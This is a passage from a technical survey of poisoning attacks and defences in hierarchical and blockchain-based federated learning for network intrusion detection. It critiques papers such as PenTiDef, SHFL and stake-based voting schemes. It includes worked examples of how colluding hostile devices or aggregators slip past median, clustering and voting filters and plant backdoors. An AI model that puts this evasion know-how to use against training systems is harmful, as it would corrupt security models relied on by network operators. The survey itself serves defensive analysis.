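Six hostile devices form a majority of their cluster, so its median is −5. Twelve can form majorities in two clusters, which makes the cluster medians −5, −5 and 1.0, and the median of those is −5. The median taken directly over all thirty device values is still 1.0.

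| Hostile devices in each cluster | Total | Flat median | Two-level median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 0 | 12 | 1.0 | −5 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 10 | 1.0 | −2 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10, 4, 4 | 18 | −5 | 1.0 |

With five hostile devices in a cluster of ten, one of the two middle values is hostile and the other is honest, so the usual median is their average, −2. The hostile devices could lower it without limit by sending lower values.

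Twelve hostile devices have no effect if they are spread evenly across the clusters. The hierarchy can withstand eighteen, more than half of the total, if ten of them are in the same cluster. It is therefore weaker than a flat system against an attacker who can choose which devices to take over, but stronger against problems confined to one place, such as a worm inside one organisation.

A hostile aggregator can distort the shared model without compromising any devices. In an equal average of three clusters it holds a third of the weight, so if the other two each send 1.0 and it sends −5, the shared value is −1.0. A single hostile device in a flat average of thirty would have to send −59 to produce the same average. A median at the top level would exclude one hostile aggregator out of three, but it would also exclude an honest cluster with unusual traffic.

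### Hostile devices in a hierarchical attack detector

In *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT*, Elmahfoud, El Hajla and colleagues (2025) tested a hierarchical system for detecting attacks on connected devices, in which hostile devices deliberately mislabelled their training data. Even a very small number of hostile devices reduced accuracy by 10.53%, from about 95% to about 85%. Recall also fell, mainly for the kinds of traffic the attackers had targeted.

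The researchers then added a defence that identified all the hostile participants and kept accuracy at 95%. This is encouraging, but the attackers were participants that submitted bad updates. A hostile aggregator running this defence could switch it off or use it as a pretext to exclude honest members.

### Hostile devices and hostile servers compared

In *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning*, Alqattan, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested hostile devices and hostile aggregators separately. They used three image datasets, divided unevenly among 100 simulated devices: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). In the three-level system, 20 regional servers each averaged the models of five devices, and a cloud server averaged the results. The four-level system added four servers between the regional servers and the cloud.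 All servers used federated averaging, and the cloud server was always honest.

| Attack | Hostile party | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flipping | 1, 5 or 10 devices | With 10 hostile devices, errors on digits rose by only 0.2%. |
| Reversing the sign of parameters | 1, 5 or 10 devices | The flat system suffered badly with 10 hostile devices. Both hierarchies suffered much less. |
| Backdoor | 1, 5 or 10 devices | Among the federated systems, it succeeded most often with four levels, then with three, and least often in the flat system. |
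| Reversing the sign of parameters | 1, 5 or 10 regional servers | In the three-level system, errors rose by at most 0.4% on digits and clothing. On photographs, they rose by 3–4% in both hierarchies. |

The hierarchy thus weakened a crude attack by devices but made a backdoor more effective. Alqattan and colleagues attribute the weakening to repeated averaging, which they say smooths out bad updates. But averaging the averages of twenty groups of five devices gives the same result as averaging all 100 devices' updates at once, so extra levels cannot by themselves weaken an attack within a round.

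A more likely explanation is that the hierarchical systems did more training. The flat system averaged its models 20 times in all, while regional servers averaged theirs 40 times in the three-level system and 120 times in the four-level one. The extra averaging gave honest devices more chances to repair the damage and hostile devices more chances to reinforce a backdoor. *Security of Distributed and Federated Deep Learning Systems* (Alqattan, 2025), a doctoral thesis that covers the same tests, similarly concludes that frequent averaging speeds up learning but amplifies targeted attacks. A fairer test would give every system the same amount of training.

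The result for hostile servers is hard to interpret. According to the text, up to 10 of the 20 regional servers were hostile. If ten servers send parameters close to $w$ and the other ten send values close to $-w$, the average is close to zero and the model should be useless, which is inconsistent with an increase in errors of only 0.4%.

The same graph in the thesis labels its horizontal axis as the *percentage* of hostile nodes. This makes no difference for devices, because there were 100, but 10% of the 20 servers is only two. The average would then be $(18w - 2w)/20 = 0.8w$. Shrinking all the parameters of such a network by a fifth barely changes which class gets the highest score, so a small increase in errors would be plausible. But the percentage reading is also problematic, because 1% of 20 servers is less than one server. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a hierarchy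 can survive when half of its aggregators are hostile.

### Hostile servers that agree with one another

Another experiment in the thesis did make half the nodes hostile, either 10 of the 20 regional servers or 50 of the 100 devices. It used the same image datasets but divided them so unevenly that each device had only a few of the ten classes. Alqattan measured how much the servers' models differed, using a score that combines four measures, including distance and direction.

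The average difference between models was lower under attack than in normal training. The honest servers' models differed because their devices had different data, while the hostile servers all pulled the model in a similar direction. Many defences rely on poisoned models standing out, but here a monitor that treated disagreement between models as a sign of trouble would have rated the system healthier when half of its servers were hostile.

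The effect of a fourth level also depended on where the hostile servers were. In a "regional" attack, two of the four regions were entirely hostile and the other two entirely honest. In a "distributed" attack, one region was hostile, one was honest and the other two were mixed. *Analysis of deep learning under adversarial attacks in hierarchical federated learning* (Alqattan, Snasel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fourth level reduced the differences between models in regional attacks, but made hostile and honest servers harder to tell apart in distributed attacks.

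Smaller differences can also mean that the models are converging on a corrupted state, so the extra level may hide an attack without reducing the damage.

### False reports in a majority vote

*TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) limits what an aggregator can report. For each parameter, a device sends only +1 or −1, the direction in which it would move the parameter. An edge server, which acts as the cluster aggregator, takes the majority vote of its devices. The cloud adds up the edge servers' votes, weighted by cluster size, and moves the parameter in the direction given by the sign of the total.

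A hostile edge server can reverse its vote but cannot exaggerate it. If edge server $q$ has weight $D_q$, the most that a set $T$ of hostile servers can change the total is

$$2\sum_{q \in T} D_q .$$

Suppose ten edge servers have three devices each and would honestly vote 8 to 2. The total is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18. If three servers on the majority side reverse their votes, the total falls to zero, a tie. The same reversal would turn an honest vote of 7 to 3 into 4 to 6, and the parameter would move the wrong way. Hostile servers can therefore change only fairly close votes.

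The researchers tested this with ten edge servers and three devices per server. The model had to sort motion data from phones into six activities. The table shows percentage accuracy after 200 rounds.

| Behaviour of hostile edge servers | 1 hostile | 2 hostile | 3 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse their votes | 93.6 | 92.3 | 90.1 |
| Vote at random | 92.8 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| Distribute inconsistent data, with checks on | 91.6 | 91.6 | 18.9 |

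Accuracy was 91.6% without an attack, and false votes from three of the ten servers lowered it by at most 1.6 percentage points. Some results under attack were slightly better than the baseline, which Joo and colleagues attribute to variation between runs. They measured overall accuracy and did not test a backdoor attack. Votes on parameters that matter only for one rare kind of input might be closer and easier to change.

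The last row concerns the protocol's privacy protection. Each edge server masks its vote, splits it into shares and sends one to every edge server, so that the cloud can recover the total but not the individual votes. A hostile server can send inconsistent shares. The cloud detects this, and with three hostile servers it aborted every round, leaving accuracy close to the 17% expected from guessing. As in one version of HBFL, a few members could stop the training by deliberately triggering detection.

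As written, the protocol should also abort when only one server sends inconsistent shares, but in the experiment it corrected the errors of one or two servers. The paper describes but does not test a fallback that would identify the servers responsible and continue without them.

None of these checks detects a false vote that a server shares out correctly. Joo and colleagues say that detecting one would require proof that the vote was computed properly, such as a zero-knowledge proof, which they leave to future work.

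The design restricts what aggregators can read. Devices split their votes into shares, so an edge server that follows the protocol learns only the majority vote. But according to the paper, this kind of protection hides the individual updates that robust aggregation rules normally require.

In a separate test with five clusters of six devices, hostile devices sent corrupted shares. One hostile device per cluster did not reduce accuracy, two reduced it from 92.3% to 90.8%, and three reduced it to 40.1%.

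### Checks at both levels

Some designs check updates inside each cluster and then check the clusters' results. In *SHFL*, Tavallaie, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2024) have each edge server rank its devices by how far their models are from the shared model. The server estimates how many devices are hostile and discards that many of the most distant models. The cloud then gives more weight to edge servers whose models are close to the shared model and whose devices have more data. On image data, SHFL reduced the effect of poisoning on accuracy by up to 31% compared with three standard rules.

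The attackers in those tests were devices. The cloud's rule is weak against a hostile edge server, which can increase its own weight by keeping its model close to the shared one and claiming to have a lot of data.

HaghighiFard and Coleri (2025), in *Secure Cluster-Based Hierarchical Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, pay more attention to the aggregators. Vehicles form clusters, each with one vehicle as its head. The head checks whether a member's update is unusually large or small and whether the update's direction has changed suddenly. The central aggregator checks the heads in a similar way and compares the clusters with one another. It temporarily blocks a head whose result points in a very different direction from the rest.

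In simulations, some vehicles added noise to their updates or reversed them. When cluster members were one hop from their head, the model converged in 17.1% less time than with defences that used only one kind of check, and in 8.7% less time than with a defence that combined two. With up to three hops, the reductions were 15.6% and 7.1%. These figures do not measure how often the system caught a dishonest head.

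The comparison between clusters depends on an honest majority. The central aggregator measures how similar the directions of two clusters' updates are, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), and scores each cluster by its average similarity to the others. Suppose two hostile clusters send the same update and the only honest one sends its opposite. Each hostile cluster scores (1 − 1)/2 = 0, while the honest one scores (−1 − 1)/2 = −1. A threshold between those scores would block the honest cluster. This is a realistic worry because, in the thesis results, hostile servers' updates were more similar to one another than honest servers' updates were.

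Honest heads also need validation data, because the design scores vehicles partly on their models' accuracy. As in WeiDetect, the quality of that data limits how reliable the check is.

### Overlapping and rotating clusters

Moving devices between clusters can help to identify the hostile ones. Gouge (2025), in *Securing Multi-Layer Federated Learning*, trains an autoencoder on the updates from edge servers to flag suspicious clusters, then scores each device by how often its cluster is flagged. If device 7 has been in three clusters and all three were flagged, while the other devices from those clusters have since been in unflagged ones, device 7 is probably hostile. The central server does not need access to individual updates. In the experiments, this method removed attackers more effectively than defences built for flat systems.

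A hostile aggregator would distort the scores, because every honest device that passed through its cluster would be partly blamed for the aggregator's behavior. But rotating devices among clusters could also expose the aggregator if the server kept scores for aggregators. A cluster that looked suspicious no matter which devices were in it would point to its aggregator. Gouge designed the method to find hostile devices and did not propose scoring aggregators.

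Rotating devices among clusters makes it more likely that hostile devices will be concentrated in two clusters in at least one round. If an operator randomly reshuffles the thirty devices from the earlier example every round, and twelve are hostile, there is a 14% chance in each round that two clusters each contain at least five hostile devices. Over ten rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is about 78%. With a fixed random arrangement, the chance stays at 14%, but if it does happen, it persists in every round.

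*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) describes the same problem for systems that sample devices in each round. Its guarantee holds only if the number of hostile devices in the sample stays within the limit in every round. In the extreme case of one device per round, with 10% of devices hostile, the chance of picking no hostile device in 50 rounds is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Larger clusters reduce the risk, but each aggregator then combines updates from more devices.

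If clusters overlap so that a device can reach two aggregators, it would be harder for one aggregator to block the device's updates, but the overlap can also help attackers. In experiments by Alqattan and colleagues, backdoors worked best when the hostile devices were within range of two regional servers, presumably because both servers included their updates. An operator using overlap as a safeguard would have to count each device only once at the top level.

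### Recording what the members sent

A ledger could do more if members wrote to it directly. Before sending its update to the aggregator, each member would record a signed hash of the update and its example count. This record is a commitment because it ties the member to that update.

If ten members have recorded commitments and the aggregator claims to represent fifteen, anyone can see the discrepancy. An aggregator that drops a member can no longer claim that the member sent nothing. It could still invent members if it controlled admission, or block real members' transactions if they could reach the ledger only through its connection.

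Hashes don't allow anyone to check the average, because nobody can add up hashes to get the hash of the sum. To show that an aggregator replaced its result, the members or an auditor would have to open the ten updates, match them to the commitments, and repeat the calculation. They could do this for a few randomly chosen clusters in each round. Every audit would reveal those members' updates to the auditor, and a false result would already be in the shared model by the time the auditor found it. (A later section covers cryptographic proofs that can verify the calculation without opening the updates.)

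Commitments also do nothing about hostile devices, which can record accurate hashes of their own bad updates.

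## Filtering updates before they are accepted: the PenTiDef system

Stopping hostile devices requires checking the updates themselves. In *PenTiDef*, Phan, Nghi and colleagues (2026) describe a system for industrial networks that tries to do this before averaging the updates. It compares the participants' models, discards the suspicious ones, adds noise to protect the training data, and coordinates the process through smart contracts on Hyperledger Fabric. Unlike WeiDetect, it needs no trusted validation set.

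### Looking inside the models

Poisoned parameters can be close to honest ones, so *FLARE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) instead examines a neural network's penultimate layer. For each input, this layer produces a list of numbers that the final layer turns into a class. Poisoned models tended to produce different numbers from honest ones, even when their parameters were similar.

In the journal version of *FLARE*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the server runs every participant's model on a small auxiliary dataset, for example ten records from a trusted participant. It measures how far each model's penultimate-layer outputs are from those of the others and gives the more distant models lower trust scores. It then averages all the updates, weighted by trust, so an unusual participant loses influence but may still contribute something. The method assumes that fewer than half of the participants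 are hostile.

*FedCC* (Jeong, Son and colleagues, 2022), designed for non-IID data, also compares penultimate layers, but it sorts the models into clusters and filters out the suspicious ones. *Fed-LSAE*, an earlier filter from the same laboratory as PenTiDef, first compresses the layer with an autoencoder. PenTiDef keeps that filter and adds the noise and the blockchain.

### One round of PenTiDef

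1. *Training and noise.* Each participant trains the shared model on its own data and adds random noise to every parameter. The noise has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, which the participant draws afresh each round from the range 0 to 0.2.

2. *Storage.* The noisy model goes to IPFS. The ledger stores its hash, the round number, the sender's certificate and the value of $\sigma$.

3. *Compression.* The filter takes the penultimate layer of each noisy model and of the previous shared model, and an autoencoder compresses each one. As the published algorithm is written, the filter reads the layer's parameters, whereas FLARE reads the layer's outputs. This is why PenTiDef needs no auxiliary traffic.

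4. *Scoring.* The filter calculates how similar each compressed layer is to that of the previous shared model.

5. *Splitting.* K-means clustering divides the scores into two groups, and the filter treats the larger group as honest.

6. *Averaging.* Federated averaging combines the noisy models in the larger group. The algorithm then sends the result to the participant with the highest score. It does not show how the others receive it.

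The similarity score is called centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ are the two compressed layers, with the mean of each column subtracted, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a layer has one column and the old values are (1, 0, −1). New values of (1, −2, 1) score 0, while (2, 0, −2) scores 1. So does (−1, 0, 1), the exact opposite of the old layer, because the formula ignores both size and sign.

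If the filter applied this formula to the raw layer, a participant could multiply all its parameters by ten without changing its score. With the autoencoder, such a change can affect the score, because the compression is usually not linear. Detection therefore depends heavily on the autoencoder, which the algorithm takes as an input and does not train.

The score also rewards participants that change little. A free rider that drew a $\sigma$ close to zero and returned the old model untrained would score almost 1 and would probably be the one to receive the new model.

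### Results with eight hostile participants

Phan and colleagues simulated 20 participants over ten rounds, with two, four or eight of them hostile throughout. The detector was a convolutional neural network that classified traffic as benign or attack. The datasets were CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which has the labelling errors described earlier, and Edge-IIoTset, which contains traffic from household and industrial devices.

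The attackers flipped labels, enlarged their parameters, planted a backdoor, trained on artificial data, or used attacks designed to defeat Krum and the median. The table shows some of the scores with eight attackers.

| Attack and dataset | Participants' data | No defence | FLARE | FedCC | PenTiDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Similar | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
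| | Non-IID | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Attack on Krum, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Similar | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| | Non-IID | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Attack on the median, Edge-IIoTset | Similar | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| | Non-IID | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Backdoor, Edge-IIoTset | Similar | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | Non-IID | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

All three filters did far better than no defence. PenTiDef usually scored highest, often by only a few hundredths, but FLARE did better against the attack on Krum in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. PenTiDef was also the fastest. Training on that dataset took 33 minutes with PenTiDef, 41 with FedCC and 65 with FLARE.

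### Scores that do not fit together

The tables in the PenTiDef paper omit the metric, so the scores could be accuracy, F1 or something else, and some of them are hard to believe. For the backdoor and the three attacks with artificial data, the undefended scores on similar data from Edge-IIoTset are identical with two, four and eight hostile participants. Eight attackers should do more damage than two, and chance variation alone should have changed some of the scores. It looks as though someone entered one set of results three times.

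With label flipping on non-IID data from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the undefended model scored slightly higher with eight attackers (0.41) than with two (0.36). In another row, a value seems to be out of place. As printed, PenTiDef's score drops to 0.50 with four attackers, and the undefended model scores 0.91 with eight.

A later table compares two kinds of neural network on the same tests. In that table, PenTiDef scores 0.95 against the attack on Krum with eight attackers and non-IID data from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but the main results give 0.89 for the same kind of network. The two scores may come from separate runs, but if scores vary by 0.06 between runs, most of PenTiDef's leads over FedCC could be due to chance.

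The undefended model may also be an unfairly weak baseline. With two label-flippers and non-IID data from Edge-IIoTset, it scored 0.37. About 71% of that dataset is benign, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 71% accurate, and one that always raised an alarm would have an F1 of 0.44. Two attackers out of 20 seem unlikely to have done so much harm by themselves. The tables include no results without attackers, so readers cannot tell how much of the low score is due to poisoning and how much to non-IID data.

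The backdoor results have a similar problem. A successful backdoor barely affects the overall score, but the score without a defence fell as low as 0.44. The simulated attack relabelled samples whose average value exceeded a threshold, so it may have behaved more like widespread label flipping. The paper does not report how often triggered attacks got past the detector.

### Where the filter actually runs

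Phan and colleagues write that the smart contracts contain the entire filter, from compression to the final split. But their analysis of the system's overhead describes the contract's input as CKA scores and metadata. If so, a program outside the contract has already computed the scores, which is the main part of the filtering.

The blockchain benchmark also suggests this. According to the paper, it ran all seven tasks defined in the contract. One creates a model record, and the other six look up records, such as those of participants classed as benign or hostile. None of them compresses a layer, calculates a score, sorts participants or averages models.

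The tested contract therefore stores verdicts computed elsewhere. Nobody can alter a verdict afterwards without being detected, but whoever runs the filter could report a false score and the contract would record it. Other nodes could detect this by downloading the noisy models, checking their hashes and repeating the calculation with the same autoencoder, but the paper does not describe such a check.

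Moving the filter into the contract would require each endorsing peer to fetch 20 model files and run the autoencoder in exactly the same way, because the peers' results must match. The designers would also have to fix the starting points for K-means, which are usually random and could lead two honest peers to different splits.

### Noise from a range that includes zero

PenTiDef's privacy claim rests on differential privacy, a formal limit on how much an output can reveal about any one record. A procedure $M$ meets the standard for given values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

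$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, an observer learns little about whether the record was in the data. For normally distributed noise, the paper gives the usual formula

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\;\Delta_2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\Delta_2$ is the largest change that one record can make to the whole update.

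A designer would normally choose $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, limit $\Delta_2$, and calculate the noise from them. PenTiDef instead draws $\sigma$ at random from 0 to 0.2, and the paper states no values for $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$. At $\sigma = 0$ there is no noise, and so no protection. At the maximum of 0.2, the formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 24 if $\delta$ is 0.00001 and $\Delta_2$ is 1. With an $\varepsilon$ that large, some outputs could be billions of times more likely with a record than without it. The formula does not guarantee even that limit, because its proof covers only values of $\varepsilon$ below 1.

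Even with the maximum noise, $\varepsilon$ would fall to 1 only if no single record could change the update by more than about 0.04. Designers usually enforce such a limit by clipping, or shrinking any contribution that is too large, but PenTiDef's algorithm has no clipping step. Each participant also releases an update in each of ten rounds, and the privacy loss accumulates.

With 20 participants and ten rounds, there are 200 draws of $\sigma$, and about 20 will fall below 0.02. The ledger records each value for auditing, so a curious member could find the updates with the least noise and try to reconstruct data from them.

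Phan and colleagues call their method *distributed* differential privacy. In that approach, each participant adds a little noise and observers see only the combined result, where the noise adds up. If 20 participants each add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.45. But PenTiDef's filter has to read each model separately, and a single model is protected only by its own participant's noise.

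With noise, training started more slowly, but the final detection scores were only about 0.01 lower than without it. None of the experiments included an attempt to recover training data from the noisy models, so they don't show how well the noise protects that data.

### When the larger group is the wrong one

PenTiDef's tests included at most eight hostile participants out of 20. If eleven sent similar updates, they would form the larger group, and the filter would keep their models and reject the honest ones.

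The filter could also fail even if most participants are honest. Suppose eight participants are hostile and 12 are honest, but three of the honest ones have unusual traffic and score about as low as the attackers. The low-scoring group then has 11 members and the high-scoring group has nine. The algorithm chooses the larger group regardless of its scores, so it would average the eight hostile models with the three unusual honest ones.

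K-means is a problem even when nobody is hostile, because it always produces the number of groups it is set to find. If five honest participants score 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.84 and 0.82, it separates the last two from the rest, and the filter discards their updates.

If the filter checks only the penultimate layer's parameters, an attacker who knows this might evade it by leaving that layer almost unchanged and poisoning the others. FLARE would be harder to evade this way because it examines the penultimate layer's outputs, which depend on all the layers before it. Phan and colleagues leave collusion and highly adaptive attacks to future work.

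### The only participant that has seen an attack

PenTiDef scores each update by comparing it with the previous shared model. The first participant to train on a new attack probably produces an unusual update, because the shared model has not yet learned that attack. That update may therefore receive the lowest score, even though it is the most useful one in the federation.

Suppose 19 honest participants score between 0.78 and 0.82, and network B, also honest but the only one hit by a new kind of flood attack, scores 0.68. K-means puts B in a group by itself, and the filter discards its update. Now suppose that eight of the other 19 are hostile and score about 0.50. B's score is closer to the honest group's than to the hostile group's, so the filter keeps the same update it discarded when every participant was honest.

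B may also be excluded again. The next shared model still lacks B's information about floods, so B's next update will probably stand out for the same reason.

PenTiDef's charts show that non-IID data lowered honest participants' scores by about 0.1, but the paper gives no count of the honest updates the filter rejected. It also tested only whether the model could tell benign traffic from attacks, so the results could hide a lost ability to detect one rare type of attack.

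*FedSecure* (Alkazaz, 2026) provides indirect evidence. It tested several aggregation rules on attack traffic from 105 real devices, divided among 100 simulated participants. The table shows F1 scores with no attackers.

| Aggregation | Mildly different data | Extremely different data |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.892 | 0.743 |
| FedProx | 0.901 | 0.805 |
| Krum | 0.882 | 0.642 |
| FedSecure | 0.908 | 0.842 |

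Krum was nearly as good as FedProx when participants had similar data, but 0.163 behind when their data was very different. Alkazaz attributes this gap to Krum rejecting honest outliers. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper also reports that Krum reached 0.80 with 30% of participants hostile when participants' data differed just as much, and it is hard to see how Krum could do so much better under attack.

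FedSecure's own filter uses DBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense groups and marks isolated points as outliers. It does not have to split the participants into two groups. Without attackers, switching off the filter raised F1 only from 0.842 to 0.848, so the filter did little overall harm.

An unusual participant that passes the filter still loses influence, because FedSecure gives more weight to updates closer in direction to the consensus. With its published setting, an update with a cosine similarity of 0.9 gets 3.3 times the weight of one with 0.3. Alkazaz acknowledges that the filter could wrongly discard "genuinely benign but atypical behaviour", but gives no count of such cases.

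In *SecureDyn-FL*, Soomro, Rehman and colleagues (2026) track how each participant's updates change over time. In one test, half of the participants have only benign traffic and the other half have only attacks. This would be a severe test for PenTiDef, since sorting participants into two groups might discard everyone who had seen an attack. Soomro and colleagues assess wrongly flagged participants with curves that plot correct alarms against false ones at every possible threshold. These curves are useful for comparing filters, but an operator needs to know the false alarm rate at the threshold in use. The curves also come from KDDCup, an older dataset, and the threat model excludes collusion.

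A preprint on a smart-city design, posted in August 2026, does report how often its filter rejected honest updates. City districts train a shared detector, and the filter checks each district's update before averaging. With five districts and no attackers, the filter made no false rejections in 150 decisions. With 20 districts, each with essentially one kind of attack in its data, it rejected honest districts' updates 80 times in ten rounds, an average of eight per round.

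Those rejections barely affected the overall result. Without attackers, the 20-district model had an F1 of 0.964 with the filter and 0.970 under plain averaging. The gap was larger with 50 districts, where F1 was 0.929 with the filter and 0.968 under plain averaging. A filter can therefore exclude a large share of honest participants while the model's overall F1 stays high. None of these results measures how well the shared model detects an attack that only one participant has seen.

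*FedREDefense* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) uses each update's own characteristics to estimate how likely it is to have come from genuine training, instead of comparing participants with one another. This could keep an honest outlier from being rejected. However, it would probably also accept updates from the poisoned gateways in the DÏoT experiment, because they trained genuinely on traffic that included malware.

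### Writing the verdict on the ledger

The smart-city design rejects updates more openly than PenTiDef does. Its filter first calculates the median of all the districts' models and quarantines any district whose model is unusually far from it. It then quarantines any remaining updates that point away from the consensus.

After each round, the aggregator records on a ledger shared by the city's agencies which districts were accepted or quarantined, their distances and directions, the thresholds, and the hash of the new shared model. A quarantined district can see why the filter excluded it and can appeal. If the district was the first to see a new attack, an analyst could examine its evidence and readmit it. But appeals would take time, and the district might have to disclose some of its traffic to win.

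The published statistics come from the aggregator. Agencies that see only these statistics and a hash can check that a district's distance exceeds the threshold, but they would need the updates themselves to check that the aggregator measured the distance correctly.

In a test of the filter's first version, two of five districts colluded and sent identical updates, using knowledge of the filter to choose the updates' distance. These updates pulled the reference point towards them, so the filter accepted both attackers and rejected the three honest districts, and F1 fell to zero. The ledger would have faithfully recorded this wrong decision, along with statistics that seemed to justify it.

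The designers then replaced an average in the direction check with a median and required the accepted group to be a majority. In the same test, the new version rejected both attackers in all ten rounds and had an F1 of 0.939. PenTiDef's tests have not included an attacker who adapts to its filter in this way, so they could not have exposed a comparable flaw.

### Throughput and use outside the laboratory

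Both ledgers were fast enough for federated training. PenTiDef's Fabric network had three organisations with two peers each and created between 28 and 85 model records per second. (The benchmark's labels are unreliable, since the run marked "5 transactions/s" sent about 28.) A round with 20 participants needs 20 records, so even the slowest run could have written them in under a second. These figures don't include the time needed to filter updates or transfer the model files.

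The smart-city team ran a Fabric 2.5.9 network with two organisations on one laptop. The network recorded 146 security alerts per second, with an average delay of 136 milliseconds. When simultaneous requests rose from 20 to 50, throughput fell slightly to 134 and the delay doubled. The network used Raft, so it could not tolerate a malicious orderer.

Before that, the team had measured 47,744 alerts per second in a simplified ledger that ran inside a single program. The real Fabric network was 327 times slower, a good reason to distrust throughput figures from simulated blockchains. Storage may be a tighter limit than throughput if a city records every alert. Each alert used about 6 kilobytes on Fabric, so ten alerts per second would fill 1.9 terabytes on every peer in a year.

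There seems to be no published account of a blockchain-based system of this kind protecting a live network. Phan and colleagues ran their experiments on one computer with 16 GB of memory and left trials on physical devices to future work. The smart-city team tested its design on public datasets and did not install it in a city.

Detecting attacks in live traffic could be much harder than in these tests. The smart-city team trained a non-federated detector on the first three days of CICIDS2017 and tested it on the fourth, which included kinds of attack absent from the training data. It caught 0.06% of the attack flows. When the team mixed the whole week's traffic and split it at random, as most experiments do, the detector's F1 was 0.98.

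## Letting participants vote on updates: stake, committees and identity

In PenTiDef and the smart-city design, one program decides which updates to accept, and the ledger records its decisions. Other designs let participants vote on the updates. The experiments on these designs show how voting holds up under attack, but they used images, loan records and hospital admissions, and none tested attack detection.

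### Staking tokens on a verdict

*Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines majority voting with financial penalties. Every participant holds tokens and must put down a deposit, or stake, before it can train or vote.

1. *Proposing.* The system picks some participants at random. They train on their own data and upload their updates.

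2. *Averaging.* Federated averaging turns the updates into a candidate model.

3. *Voting.* Randomly chosen voters test the candidate on private data of their own. If voter $k$ measured a score of $s_k^{t-1}$ in the previous round, it accepts the candidate when

$$s_k^{t} \ge (1-\varepsilon)\, s_k^{t-1} .$$

In the experiments $\varepsilon$ was 0.05, so voters tolerated a drop of up to 5%.

4. *Payment.* The candidate becomes the shared model if more than half of the voters accept it. Voters in the minority lose their stakes to the majority. If the vote goes against the candidate, its proposers lose their stakes too, and the proposers of the next accepted model share them. Anyone who can no longer pay a stake has to leave.

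Suppose 45 voters stake 8 tokens each, and 36 accept while 9 reject. The 9 lose 72 tokens in total, and each of the 36 gains 2.

Private test data is a real strength of this scheme, because an attacker can't tune a poisoned update to pass a test it has never seen. Dong and colleagues tried the scheme with 50 participants, of whom five trained and 45 voted in each round. The attackers trained on wrong labels while keeping their parameters close to the shared model. The table shows accuracy for a model that predicts loan defaults, and AUC for one that finds diseases in chest X-rays. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

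| Hostile participants | Loans, plain averaging | Loans, with voting | X-rays, plain averaging | X-rays, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.969 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 0.801 | 0.952 | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.483 | 0.673 |

Without attackers, plain averaging scored 0.975 on loans and 0.695 on X-rays. Voting therefore made little difference when there were few attackers, but recovered most of the drop in score when there were many.

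The voters see only the averaged model, so they can't tell which proposer spoiled it, and if they reject it, every proposer loses its stake. If 20 of the 50 participants are hostile, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the other four proposers alongside an honest one is an attacker. Dong and colleagues found that large stakes drove out honest participants sooner when many others were hostile, while small stakes left attackers in the system longer.

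Averaging can also hide a poisoned update from the voters. In a run with few attackers, the voters rejected nothing until about round 32. If five of the 50 participants were hostile, about 42% of rounds would have included at least one of them, so the voters had probably accepted about 13 averages containing a poisoned update by then. Voters could also miss a slow decline, because each one compares the candidate model only with the previous round's. Ten successive drops of 5% would leave the score at about 60% of its starting value without any vote to reject.

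### Agreeing on a record and judging a model

A system with enough honest nodes to agree on what the record contains can still reach the wrong verdict when participants vote on an update. A sound verdict requires a majority of voters who are honest and whose test data would expose a fault in the update.

Suppose seven honest companies each run a working node and vote on every model. Infected devices at another participant have poisoned its update, so the candidate model treats traffic from one botnet as benign. Six of the companies have never had that botnet on their networks, so their scores don't change and they accept the model.

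The seventh node has 20 botnet flows among its 1,000 test flows. The accuracy it measures falls from 97% to 95%, but under Dong and colleagues' rule it would reject the model only below 92.15%, so it also accepts. The vote is unanimous, the ledger records it correctly, and the federation adopts a detector with a backdoor.

The seventh company could catch the backdoor by measuring the detection rate for each type of attack and rejecting the model if any of these rates drops sharply. But it would lose the vote six to one and forfeit its stake to the six companies that missed the backdoor.

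More voters would not help if few of them have examples of the attack. Suppose each voter has a 30% chance of holding such examples, and that every voter who has them rejects the model. A majority then rejects it about 13% of the time with seven voters, and less than 1% of the time with 45.

Dong and colleagues avoided this difficulty in the X-ray experiment by keeping only the ten most common diseases, so that every participant could have examples of each. But companies that share an attack detector often join because they lack examples of one another's attacks.

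### Public or private test data

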